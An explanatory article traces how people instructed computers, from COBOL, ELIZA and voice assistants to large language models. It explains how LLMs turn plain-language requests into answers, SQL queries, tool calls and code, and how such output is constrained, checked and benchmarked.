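# Instructing computers in plain language: how large language models changed an interface built on formal code

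## How people instructed computers before language models

Natural-language instruction means telling a computer what to do in a human language, such as English, instead of in a notation designed for machines. For most of the history of computing, it hardly worked. A processor carries out only a limited set of numbered operations, such as adding two values or jumping to a different instruction. To get a computer to do something new, people had to learn a programming language or use a program someone else had written. Large language models changed this in the early 2020s. They are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow requests. A user can now type a request in everyday language, and the model either carries it out or writes a program that does.

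People wanted to instruct computers in plain language long before large language models existed. Grace Hopper, a mathematician and US Navy officer, proposed English keywords for data processing in 1953, and programmers were using a language of that kind by the end of the decade. Every such system accepted only some English, and its users had to find out which wording worked.

### Formal languages, scripts and translation layers

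A formal language is a notation with fixed rules of grammar and meaning, in which each valid statement has one defined effect. Examples include Python, a general-purpose programming language, and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A script is a sequence of instructions or replies that someone writes in advance and the computer follows as written.

Suppose a person wants to rename the photos in a folder by date. Said to a colleague, that is the whole request. As a Python script it might look like this:

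```python
from pathlib import Path
from datetime import datetime

folder = Path("holiday")
photos = sorted(folder.glob("*.jpg"), key=lambda p: p.stat().st_mtime)
for number, photo in enumerate(photos, start=1):
    day = datetime.fromtimestamp(photo.stat().st_mtime).strftime("%Y-%m-%d")
    photo.rename(folder / f"{day}_{number:03}.jpg")
```

The first two lines load tools for handling files and dates. The script then opens the folder called "holiday", lists every file whose name ends in ".jpg", sorts the list by date, and renames the photos in order, so the earliest gets a name such as 2024-07-14_001.jpg.

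The programmer had to settle several things that the request left open. The script treats only files ending in ".jpg" as photos, so it skips pictures in other formats. It dates each photo by when the file last changed, so a picture cropped yesterday gets yesterday's date, even though the camera stored the real one inside the file. If the owner later adds an older photo and runs the script again, all the numbers shift by one, and on a Mac or Linux machine one photo can overwrite another from the same day without warning. A colleague doing the job by hand would stop at that point, but the computer continues because the script contains no instruction to stop.

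A translation layer is anything that stands between what a person wants and the machine's instructions. For a manager with a question about the payroll, it was usually a programmer. Software layers accumulated over time. Early programmers wrote machine code, the numeric codes for the machine's operations. Grace Hopper and her staff then built A-0, which the Computer History Museum's *Hopper, Grace oral history* (1980) credits as the first compiler, a program that turns instructions in a more readable notation into machine code. Command lines let a user type one short instruction at a time, such as one to rename a file. Graphical interfaces replaced many typed commands with icons and menus, though usability researcher Jakob Nielsen puts both in the same paradigm because the user still gives commands one at a time.

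Clicking and dragging is an example of direct manipulation, which means acting on visible objects with immediate and reversible effects. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?*, trace its success to tasks in which the picture on the screen closely resembles what the user is making, such as a letter or an image. A program has no such picture because it covers many possible courses of events, most of them in the future. The owner of the photos can rename four hundred of them by hand, but no icon stands for "every photo, including next summer's". Researchers tried to get around this with programming by demonstration, in which the user performs a task once or twice and the software generalizes from the example. Sarkar and colleagues note that it never spread widely and survives mostly in macro recorders, which replay a series of actions.

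### Dialogues written in advance

Programmers wrote scripts for conversation as well as calculation. The best-known case is ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations with users of a shared computer at MIT. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the mechanism in full, partly to demystify it. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords and, if it finds several, favors the highest-ranked one. Each keyword has templates for splitting a sentence into parts and rules for building a reply from those parts.

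Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), inserts the third part into a stock phrase, so the program prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU without using the meaning of "hate". A stricter template, (0 YOU 1 ME), allows exactly one word between YOU and ME. It does not match "It seems you love and hate me", so the program tries the next template. If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a content-free remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

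Weizenbaum called the collection of keywords and rules a script. He stored it as data, separate from the program, so that anyone could write a new one, and scripts soon existed in Welsh and German. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports getting the original code running again after some sixty years. The program first prompted the user to choose a script. With the 1966 script loaded, it reproduced the conversation that Weizenbaum had published, except in two places.

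That script imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose the role because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. The user supplies the understanding that the program lacks, which works only as long as the program never has to do anything beyond replying.

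The voice assistants that Apple, Amazon and Google put into phones and speakers in the 2010s had to act on what users said. Their developers drew up a fixed list of intents, the actions the assistant could perform, and gave each intent a set of slots for the details it needed. Take the request "Wake me at seven tomorrow". Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and a classifier trained on sample phrasings picks the intent for setting an alarm. Another component marks "seven" as the time and "tomorrow" as the date. An ordinary program then receives something like SetAlarm(time = 07:00, date = tomorrow), sets the alarm, and plays a prepared confirmation with the two values filled in. "Get me up at seven tomorrow" leads to the same result, which is an advance on ELIZA's templates. If the user leaves out the time, the program plays a prepared question asking for it.

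Given the request "Wake me an hour before my first meeting, unless it's been canceled", the classifier will probably still pick the alarm, but the sentence doesn't contain the clock time that the time slot needs. Depending on the design, the assistant asks for the time again, apologizes, or sets an alarm for an hour from now. Even if the developers added a slot for calendar events, no slot would hold the condition "unless it's been canceled". A programmer could connect the phone's calendar and alarm clock in an afternoon, but until someone does, the request has no intent to match. Van Brummelen, Weng and colleagues (2020) observed in *CONVO* that conversational agents still mostly served short exchanges with a single goal, and that researchers knew little about using them to build programs.

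### COBOL and the look of English

Hopper turned to English because of her customers. History of Information's *UNIVAC II mainframe computer system* quotes her recalling that businessmen told her to "throw those symbols out" because they had no time to learn them. She thought they would not learn mathematics, even if they could. Her managers considered her 1953 proposal infeasible, but by early 1955 her team had a specification and a working prototype. The language, later called FLOW-MATIC, was the main forerunner of COBOL, which a group of computer makers and users first specified in 1959.

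COBOL is a formal language that uses English words. To calculate someone's pay, a programmer can write MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAYAMOUNT. IBM's *System 360 COBOL Program Fundamentals Reference Handbook* (1966) lists easy reading among the language's aims, for non-programmers as well as programmers, and this line is easy to read. Writing COBOL is harder because the wording must follow strict rules. IBM (1970) introduced the language as "similar to English" and added in the next paragraph that any violation of the manual's rules counted as an error. A clerk who wrote "pay everyone their hours times their rate" would not have written a valid program, even though the English is clear.

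John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, compared the result to "a tank controlled by reins and spurs" in *Programming a computer in English* (1990), a short unpublished note. He argued that the power of natural language does not come from its syntax, so a programming language gains little by imitating it. The features he wanted to borrow instead included common sense and the ability to refer to the past. He also noted that people invented mathematical notation because ordinary language was worse for the purpose, an argument that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra took much further.

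### What people write when nobody gives them a grammar

COBOL's designers had decided what English instructions should look like. Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, studied what people would write on their own. Miller, who worked at IBM, recruited fourteen undergraduates with no computing experience. The students imagined that they were clerks in a personnel office with three files on the company's employees. Two files were sorted by name. The third, which held job titles and ratings, was sorted by employee number, so a clerk who had only a name had to look up the number elsewhere first. Each student received the same six problems in random order and typed step-by-step instructions that a new clerk could follow. Four problems asked for a list of employees who met some condition, such as earning more than eight dollars an hour and being over fifty. One asked for everyone's wages,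 and one asked for a new employee's details to be added to the right files. Training and problems took about four hours on average.

The students left out more actions as the problems got harder. Across all fourteen students, Miller counted one missing action in each of the two easiest problems, 13 in the third, and 54 in the fourth, or almost four per student. The fourth problem combined two alternative conditions and all three files, and students most often left out the lookup between files. In the wage problem, some students never mentioned multiplying hours by pay.

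What they did write was unlike a program in other ways:

- They almost never wrote down what to do when a test failed. The full "if, then, else" of programming languages did not occur once.
- They worked on whole groups ("make a list of all employees over 50") and hardly ever went through the records one at a time. The phrase "over 50" also leaves the reader to work out that the number is an age, and most of the students' tests had this form.
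- In 42 percent of their references to data, a reader needed information from outside the step to know what the writer meant. In more than half of those cases the previous line was not enough.

Miller also noticed that English instructions and programs order their steps differently, and illustrated this with an invented task about Christmas decorations. The English version begins with the main action, packing large red decorations twelve to a box, and specifies unbroken ones only in its last line. The program version first tests each ball for color, size and damage, and the instruction to pack is inside three nested loops. A machine that carried out the English one sentence at a time would pack many broken decorations before it reached the instruction to use unbroken ones.

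The students used only 610 different words in a total of 8,708, and they used them in much the same way, so vocabulary was not the obstacle. The obstacles Miller named were style, the dependence of meaning on context, and knowledge of the world. To test the last of these, he showed about two dozen other people a fragment with instructions to check whether a person was over fifty and then write down the name. When asked what to do if the person was younger, nearly all of them said that of course one goes on to the next person, although the fragment did not include that instruction. The shampoo instruction "rinse, and repeat" also relies on the reader's knowledge, because followed literally it would never end.

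Miller concluded that the technology for an unrestricted English interface was "simply not there". He also doubted that such an interface would turn everyone into a programmer, but his data support this less clearly. The students may have known the full procedure and failed to write it down, or they may never have thought it through, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It was also small, and the students were writing for a new clerk, so it was sensible to leave out what any clerk would know. The omissions are therefore partly evidence of how well people judge what a human reader knows, and computers in 1981 lacked that knowledge.

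A 2025 experiment bears on the question that Miller could not settle. In *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, Pickering, Williams and colleagues had online workers describe small calculations, such as adding up the positive numbers in a list, to another person or to a language model, then tested whether the receiver could produce the right answers. People with programming experience tended to get the task across more successfully, but their advantage was "not overwhelming". The gap would probably be wider if the whole difficulty lay in thinking procedurally.

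### Later attempts

Research on programming in natural language then declined. Lieberman and Liu (2006), two researchers at the MIT Media Lab, returned to this "old dream" in *Feasibility Studies for Programming in Natural Language*. They argued that a partial understanding of English might be enough. In their view, better parsers could recover the grammar of most sentences, a dialogue could clear up what remained vague, and the user could show the system an example when both failed.

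*NLP (Natural Language Processing) for NLP (Natural Language Programming)*, by Mihalcea, Liu and Lieberman, describes how the program Metafor turns the sentence "There is a bar with a bartender who makes drinks" into code. The bar and the bartender become objects, and the verb becomes a function, makeDrink, that the bartender can perform. If a later sentence mentions that the bar is a kind of store, Metafor reorganizes the code to fit. A companion system treated plural nouns as a sign of repetition. For example, "read the values" implies a loop, but "write the number of integers" does not, because "integers" only modifies "number".

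*Metafor* produced a program skeleton, with the structure in place and most of the content missing. According to the MIT Media Lab's page on the system, it could not turn arbitrary English into complete code. In a test with thirteen people, the non-programmers estimated that it saved them 22 percent of their time, and the intermediate programmers estimated 11 percent. These were only the participants' own estimates, and *Metafor* was really a brainstorming tool. An example in Mihalcea and colleagues' paper shows how easily even people can change the meaning when they translate English into code. The paper prints an English assignment that calls for random numbers from 0 to 99 next to the Perl program that an ideal system would produce from it, but the program computes 1 + rand(99), which can never be 0.

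Inform 7, which also appeared in 2006, took the opposite approach and limited itself to one subject, text adventure games. An author can write "The Kitchen is a room. The knife is in the Kitchen." and the compiler creates a kitchen with a knife in it. To stop the player from picking up the knife, the author writes a rule that begins "Instead of taking the knife". The sentence "The knife is too sharp to pick up" is just as clear to a human reader, but it does not create that rule.

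Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematical software Mathematica and the question-answering site Wolfram|Alpha, made the most confident forecast. In *Programming with Natural Language Is Actually Going to Work*, Wolfram (2010) predicted that natural language would become a ubiquitous way of telling computers what to do. He admitted that a few years earlier he would have called the idea hopeless, but he changed his mind because of Wolfram|Alpha. The new version of Mathematica could turn a short English phrase into a line of code, and it displayed the code so that a user could check it, keep it and discard the English. Wolfram had expected vagueness to be a serious problem, since one phrase can describe many programs. In practice, he reported, there was usually one obvious reading, and the software could show that first and let the user pick another with a click.

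He turned out to be right about the outcome. But his evidence in 2010 came from short phrases in specific areas that his staff had built one at a time, and he complained that he could find few collections of English descriptions matched with precise programs. It is also much easier to find an "obvious" reading of a phrase about the planets than of a page of requirements.

### Why each system took only part of English

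Miller observed that in a programming language, one sentence structure corresponds to one command. In English, the same command can take a huge variety of forms, and the same form can express very different commands depending on the words in it. Before language models, people had to match English phrasings to commands by hand or with samples collected for a known list of actions. In an English-like compiler that Hackaday reviewed, for example, the routine for clearing the screen begins with a list of the phrases that may call it. "Erase the screen" and "blank out the screen" work, but "blank the screen" fails because it is not on the list.

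Adding more phrases would have fixed that particular failure, but it would not have supplied the knowledge that Miller's two dozen readers used when they went on to the next person. Nobody had a way to write all of that knowledge down, so designers kept to areas that required little of it, such as payrolls, alarms and imaginary kitchens.

Users could not easily tell which English a system would accept. A menu shows every option and a formal language has a manual, but a blank input line gives no such guidance. Systems also responded differently to English they could not handle. COBOL's compiler clearly rejected the statement, while ELIZA changed the subject. A system built to find the nearest match could return a confident-sounding answer to a different question. One of Wolfram's readers found that Wolfram|Alpha gave the number when asked to calculate pi, but returned information about the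 circumference of a circle when asked for the ratio of a circle's diameter to its circumference. The reader had inverted the ratio, but most people would have known what he meant.

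## How a language model turns a request into a computation

A large language model accepts any text, not just phrases from a fixed list. It converts the text into numbers and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. The model repeats this calculation to produce an answer, a program or an instruction for other software, depending on what the earlier text makes likely.

### From words to probabilities

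Software first cuts the text into tokens, short strings such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each token has an integer that indexes into the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of tokens (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The vocabulary has 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3 (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*). Common words usually have their own token, and rarer words split into several. Any string can be spelled out in tokens, so a typing error or an unlisted phrase such as "blank the screen" does not stop the process.

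The tokens then pass through a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Sarkar and colleagues describe the network as repeatedly updating its representation of each token with a weighted average of the others. This lets the network use context to interpret words, so it treats "March" after "ordered since" as a month rather than a way of walking. At the end, the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

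Let x stand for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the output. The probability of the whole output is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The prompt appears in every factor, so changing one word of a request can shift the probability of every token that follows. Each output token also affects the probabilities of later ones. Current models use this by generating reasoning before the answer, which makes a good answer more likely.

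To produce text, the software picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, covers several ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, often after adjusting them with a number called the temperature, T. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability becomes:

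P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73 percent at a temperature of T = 1. This rises to 88 percent at T = 0.5 and falls to 62 percent at T = 2. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 90 percent.

Small uncertainties add up over a long output. If a query has 40 tokens and each has a probability of 99 percent, that exact query has a probability of about 67 percent, so the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. Many differences are harmless, because two queries can be written differently and still return the same rows.

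### Why the likely continuation fits the request

Nothing in next-token prediction requires the continuation to be useful. That comes from the training text and from further training on requests.

In the first stage, called pre-training, developers run the network on a huge collection of text and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Much of the text comes from web pages. One project, Common Crawl, was gathering about 20 terabytes a month in 2022, according to Sarkar and colleagues. The collection also includes code from public repositories, along with programmers' descriptions of code, such as comments above functions, function names like sort_by_date, manual pages, and forum questions with solutions below them. A network predicts the code below the comment "skip customers who have canceled" better if its weights link that wording to a test on a status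 field. Programmers had been writing rough descriptions as comments for decades when Wolfram complained in 2010 that he could find few English descriptions matched with precise programs.

Researchers had already suggested that code would suit such methods. Sarkar and colleagues cite the "naturalness hypothesis", which holds that software is a form of human communication with statistical properties similar to those of ordinary text. In an early test, a simple model of word sequences completed Java code better than the completion feature of Eclipse, a standard programming tool. In 2021, Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code, solved 47 of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt. Each problem gave a function's name, its inputs and a description in English, and several tests checked the result.

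The ordinary text in a language model's training data matters as much as the code. Miller's readers knew that a clerk who finds someone under fifty goes on to the next person. No one had to write that rule into the model, because the ordinary text includes many procedures, stories and explanations that depend on such knowledge.

A model that has only been pre-trained is hard to instruct. Given the question "Which customers have not ordered since March?", it may continue with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from examples of requests being carried out. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and people, another model or an automatic test scores them. Training then makes high-scoring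 responses more probable. Reinforcement learning works well for code because software can run a program and check its output.

A model can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. In the talk *Large language models and the end of programming*, Welsh (2023) showed a prompt with two worked examples for a stock-price function. The first contains a question about Apple's current price, a call to the function with the code AAPL, and a sentence giving the returned number. The second contains the same kind of call, but the question is only how Tesla is doing. A model given this prompt will probably follow the same pattern for a question about a third company, even if the question never mentions a price.

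Developers now depend less on such examples. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a description of each tool goes into the prompt in a syntax that the company has trained its models on. The guide warns that adding examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models. It instead recommends an "intern test", in which developers check whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets.

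The user's sentence is often a small part of the prompt. Bolin explains that in OpenAI's Codex, it comes after general instructions, tool descriptions, rules on which folders the agent may change, and the name of the current folder. Each part has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Everything reaches the network as one sequence of tokens, so these priorities affect the output only because OpenAI has trained its models to follow them.

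### When the output is the answer

For some requests, the tokens the model generates are the result. If a user asks for a French version of a letter, the model outputs the letter in French. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to the company's Claude models, lists translation, summaries and general-knowledge questions as tasks that need no outside tool. Image generation is similar, except that the network produces image data, which software displays as a picture.

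A shop owner could handle the question about customers this way by pasting the customer list and the year's orders into the prompt. The model might then output "Three customers have not ordered since March: Abel, Okafor and Lindqvist." It compares the names and dates through the same arithmetic that produces any other text, and neither a person nor the model writes a program for the task. The owner therefore has no query to inspect or run again next month, and can check the answer only by going through the orders.

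The method also works only for limited amounts of data. A model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including both the prompt and the output. The records of a shop with forty customers fit easily, but a retailer's ten years of orders do not. If the owner pastes in no customer data, a well-trained model will usually respond with a request for it, but it can also generate a list of invented names.

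### When the output is code or a tool call

The model can instead write an instruction in a formal language, which ordinary software then carries out. Suppose that the shop keeps its data in two tables, one with the customers' names and one with a row for each order. The application puts the names of the tables and columns into the prompt, along with today's date, in December 2026. The model might output this SQL:

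```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM customers AS c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM orders AS o
    WHERE o.customer_id = c.id
      AND o.order_date >= '2026-03-01'
);
```

The query returns the names of all customers with no orders on or after March 1, 2026. The database runs it exactly as if a programmer had typed it, and can search millions of rows without any of them passing through the model.

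Like the script that renamed the photos, the query includes choices that the request left open. An order on March 10 counts as an order since March, though some people would start counting in April. The list includes customers who have never ordered, and a canceled order counts as an order. The owner no longer has to write SQL, but someone who can read it can find all three choices in the query.

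The model cannot run the query itself. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." It outputs a tool call, a short structured text that gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The usual format is JSON, a notation for labeled data:

```json
{
  "name": "run_query",
  "arguments": {
    "sql": "SELECT c.name FROM customers AS c WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders AS o WHERE o.customer_id = c.id AND o.order_date >= '2026-03-01')"
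  }
}
```

The shop's application reads this text, sends the SQL to the database, and adds the returned rows to the prompt. It then runs the model again to write a reply to the owner. Some tools accept plain text instead of JSON. In a Microsoft demonstration, GPT-5 passes a complete SQL query to a tool this way.

A developer can also offer a narrower tool that takes only a date. The model then calls find_inactive_customers(since = 2026-03-01), which runs SQL the developer wrote in advance. This call looks much like the SetAlarm instruction of older voice assistants, but the developer no longer has to collect sample phrasings for each action, because a sentence describing the tool is usually enough.

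The developer still decides what a tool can express. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a customer who wants to see all orders from May of last year that were "fulfilled but not delivered on time". The query tool accepts a table name, a list of columns and a list of comparisons, which can compare one column with another. The model can therefore select late orders by requiring the delivery date to be later than the expected delivery date. But the tool covers a single table of orders and can only select rows from it. It cannot express "customers for whom no order exists", so the shop owner's question would fail however clearly the owner phrased it.

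### Keeping the output inside a grammar

Software that receives a tool call needs it in exactly the right form. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking system that expects the passenger count as a number, such as 2. A model might supply text instead, such as "two" or "2" in quotation marks, and the booking function would break.

Training reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. In OpenAI's 2024 test with complicated formats, a model trained to follow them did so 93 percent of the time. Constrained decoding, which restricts the choice of tokens so that the output must obey a formal grammar, raised this to 100 percent.

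At every step, a checker looks at the output so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and picks a token from those still allowed. In OpenAI's example, the format allows a single field called "value", containing a number. An opening brace is valid at the start, but not once the output has reached `{"val`, when only tokens that continue the word "value" are allowed.

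Suppose the model is filling in the date for find_inactive_customers, and the grammar requires year, month and day in digits. For the next token, the model gives "March" a probability of 60 percent, "2026" 30 percent and "2025" 10 percent. The checker removes "March" because no valid date starts that way. After rescaling, "2026" has 75 percent and "2025" has 25 percent. The tool is certain to receive a date, but one time in four the year will be 2025, which is wrong.

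*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states the same limit in general terms: the method guarantees the form of a completed output, but not that the program will finish running or do what the user meant. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) adds that software usually cannot measure how useful an output is while the model is generating it. Most methods therefore enforce the form and otherwise stay as close as possible to the model's probabilities.

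Developers can extend the constraints to some aspects of meaning. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, connected GPT-5 to a map editor and allowed only edits that refer to existing map layers and data columns. In one example, a user asks for the Democratic vote share by precinct in "a political color scheme". The output is four formal edits that set the map type, the data column, how the values are grouped, and a red-to-blue scale. All four are valid, but the name of the chosen column, pct_dem_lead, suggests that it holds the party's lead over its opponent rather than its share of the vote. The two measures differ because a candidate with 40 percent of the vote may be 20 points behind or 5 points ahead.

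Checking the grammar used to take a noticeable amount of time, because a simple checker has to test every token in the vocabulary at every step. Li and colleagues avoid this by working out in advance which tokens are valid in each situation. They report that this makes the check up to 700 times faster for complex programming languages and lets models generate text at almost their normal speed.

### Agents that correct their own output

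A single query works if the model has guessed right about the data, but an agent can inspect the data first and try again if a query fails. In OpenAI's Codex, as Bolin describes it, the model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call. The software runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message, which ends the turn. The network's weights don't change during the loop, so any information the agent has gathered has to be in the prompt.

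Suppose the shop owner asks an agent the question about customers, but this time the prompt doesn't include the column names. The agent's first query uses a column called ordered_at, and the database returns an error because no such column exists. With that error in the prompt, the model makes a call to list the columns, which include order_date, stored as text. Another call fetches a few sample rows, one of which contains the date 14/03/2026.

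That sample matters, because the query shown earlier would now go badly wrong without any error message. A database that compares these dates as text, character by character, puts 14/03/2026 before 2026-03-01, since 1 comes before 2. The query would count every order placed on the 21st of a month or later, in any year, and ignore all the others. Having seen the format, the agent can rearrange each date before comparing it:

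```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM customers AS c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM orders AS o
    WHERE o.customer_id = c.id
      AND substr(o.order_date, 7, 4) || substr(o.order_date, 4, 2) >= '202603'
);
```

The last condition takes the year and month from the text, joins them into 202603, and compares the result. The agent then writes its reply, ideally noting that it counted orders placed in March.

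The same loop could handle the request that the voice assistants failed to carry out, to wake someone an hour before the first meeting unless it has been canceled. One call reads the calendar and, if the meeting is still there, a second sets the alarm. No developer has to connect the two programs specifically for this request, as long as the agent has a tool for each.

The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) traces how systems that answer questions from databases moved from hand-written templates to agents of this kind. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues tested a current agent. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a read-only database tool and told it to run at most eight queries per question. It correctly answered 77.26 percent of 796 questions from BIRD, a benchmark built from large, untidy databases.

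The expert hint that BIRD supplies with each question, which a shop owner would not have, may have raised that score, while errors in some of its reference answers may have lowered it. The model had probably also seen much of the material before. Memon and colleagues tested it on three public collections without giving it any information about the databases, and it could reproduce between 48 and 92 percent of the reference queries word for word, depending on the collection. They then wrote 227 new questions on databases published after the model's training data ended, and the agent answered 97.4 percent correctly. Because the questions were different, the two scores do not show that new databases are easier, but recall cannot explain the second score.

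Company databases can be harder to query. *APEX-SQL* (2026) points out that their column names are often opaque, so a model that cannot look at the data has to guess what they mean. The paper's system explores the data before writing the final query. It scored 70.7 percent on BIRD's development questions, but 53.0 percent on a benchmark modeled on large company databases.

Agents that write programs get similar feedback from a compiler or from tests. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) justifies adding a compiler on the grounds that larger models and more training data improve generated code but cannot guarantee that it will even run. A compiler reports errors such as a missing bracket or an undefined name, which the agent can then repair, but it cannot detect that the program includes canceled orders the owner wanted to leave out. An agent can discover that kind of mistake only if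 something in the prompt, the data or a test reveals it.

### Why a model is not a compiler

The model resembles a compiler in that it turns the owner's English into working SQL. The owner need not look at the SQL, just as most programmers never look at what their compiler produces.

Comparing a language model to a compiler fails because a compiler starts from a formal language, in which the source text already has a fixed meaning that the output must preserve. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compiler work, treats preserving meaning as something traditional compilers must guarantee, and warns that language models can introduce subtle bugs. When the source is a program, engineers can at least look for such bugs by comparing its behavior with that of the output. A request in plain language, however, can have more than one meaning. "Which customers have not ordered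 since March?" leaves unclear whether an order on March 10 counts. It would be reasonable to write a query that counts orders from the start of March or one that counts them from the start of April, and the two can return different customers.

Randomness is the more obvious difference between language models and compilers, but it is less important. Sarkar and colleagues noted in 2022 that compilers consistently give the same output for the same input, that programming tools based on models did not, and that developers could enforce consistency. Even a model that always chose March 1 would be making a choice that the owner never expressed.

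They also report a remark by the computer scientist Tony Hoare that a compiler maps a program to a finite set of valid programs in the target language, whereas infinitely many programs may satisfy a specification (a statement of what the result must be). A request in English resembles a specification in this respect, but it is looser than a formal one. A formal specification determines which programs satisfy it, while people can disagree about whether a query answers the owner's question.

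English also covers a wider range of detail than any one programming language. A prompt can describe a whole application in two sentences or spell out an algorithm line by line, and the less it specifies, the more the model has to fill in. Compilers reject code that breaks their rules, but a model can produce a plausible program from a contradictory or incomplete request. Sarkar and colleagues found no equivalent of compiler warnings in the tools of 2022. Agents have narrowed that gap somewhat because, as Bolin notes, a turn may end with a question to the user, but whether it does depends on the model's training and not on a rule of English.

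Memon and colleagues built a system that divides the work between a small model and an ordinary compiler. The model reads the question and fills in a plan with a fixed set of slots, such as which columns to show and which values to filter by. The compiler then works out how to connect the tables and turns the plan into SQL. It always produces the same query for a given database and plan. The plan format can express 84.6 percent of the reference queries in BIRD's development set. When the system's confidence in its answer is low, it passes the question to a Claude agent, which writes its own SQL if none of the suggested queries fits.

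## What plain-language requests opened: code, translation, images and sound

A shop owner used to need a programmer to write a small program, a translator or a translation website to put a letter into French, and an illustrator or several evenings with a drawing program to make a picture for the shop window. As of late 2026, the owner can type all three requests into the same text box and get something back within minutes.

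It is harder to judge how good the results are, because success means something different in each field. A program can be tested on inputs with known answers, but a translation has no single right answer, and an attractive picture can still show the wrong thing.

### Programs from a description

HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming problems on which OpenAI first tested Codex, set the pattern for measuring how well models write code from a description. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) explain that they used handwritten problems because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. The English descriptions often include a few examples. A grader runs each function the model writes through a set of tests, 7.7 per problem on average,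 and accepts it only if it passes all of them.

Most researchers had previously scored a model's code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. That method penalizes correct programs that are written differently, and it can reward wrong ones, since changing a plus sign to a minus may ruin a program but leave its text almost identical. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than its correct ones did.

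In one of the problems, the function must add up the odd numbers that stand in even positions of a list. The description doesn't settle whether the first position is number 0, as Python programmers count, or number 1. An example does: for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, so 5 and 7 must be the numbers in even positions. Now suppose a model overlooks the word "odd" and writes this:

```python
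def solution(lst):
    return sum(lst[0::2])
```

The function adds up every number in an even position. It correctly returns 12 for the first list and 9 for a list of five threes. The mistake shows only with a list such as 30, 13, 24, 321, for which the function returns 54 instead of 0. A grader that tested only the first two lists would have accepted the function.

Codex had a 17 percent chance of solving this problem in one attempt. Because attempts differ, Chen and colleagues report a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. If a model has made n attempts at a problem and c of them were correct, the estimate is:

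pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. If 34 of 200 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 17 percent and pass@10 is about 85 percent.

Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. GPT-3 solved none. The higher figure is of limited use to someone without tests, who must still find the working program among a hundred candidates. Chen and colleagues measured how much tests help, using a version of Codex trained further on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 77.5 percent of the problems when tests picked the best of a hundred attempts, and 44.5 percent when the software picked the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability.

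HumanEval's tests missed some mistakes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests and ran a range of models again. Nearly all the scores fell, by up to 19.3 percent for single attempts, because some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

### Changes to software that already exists

Programmers spend much of their time changing existing programs, a skill that short coding exercises test little. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it stood before the developers' change, and must change the code to resolve it.

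The change counts as a fix only if it passes two groups of tests, neither of which the model sees. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second group passes both before and after the fix, so it catches a change that breaks something else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and published the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified.

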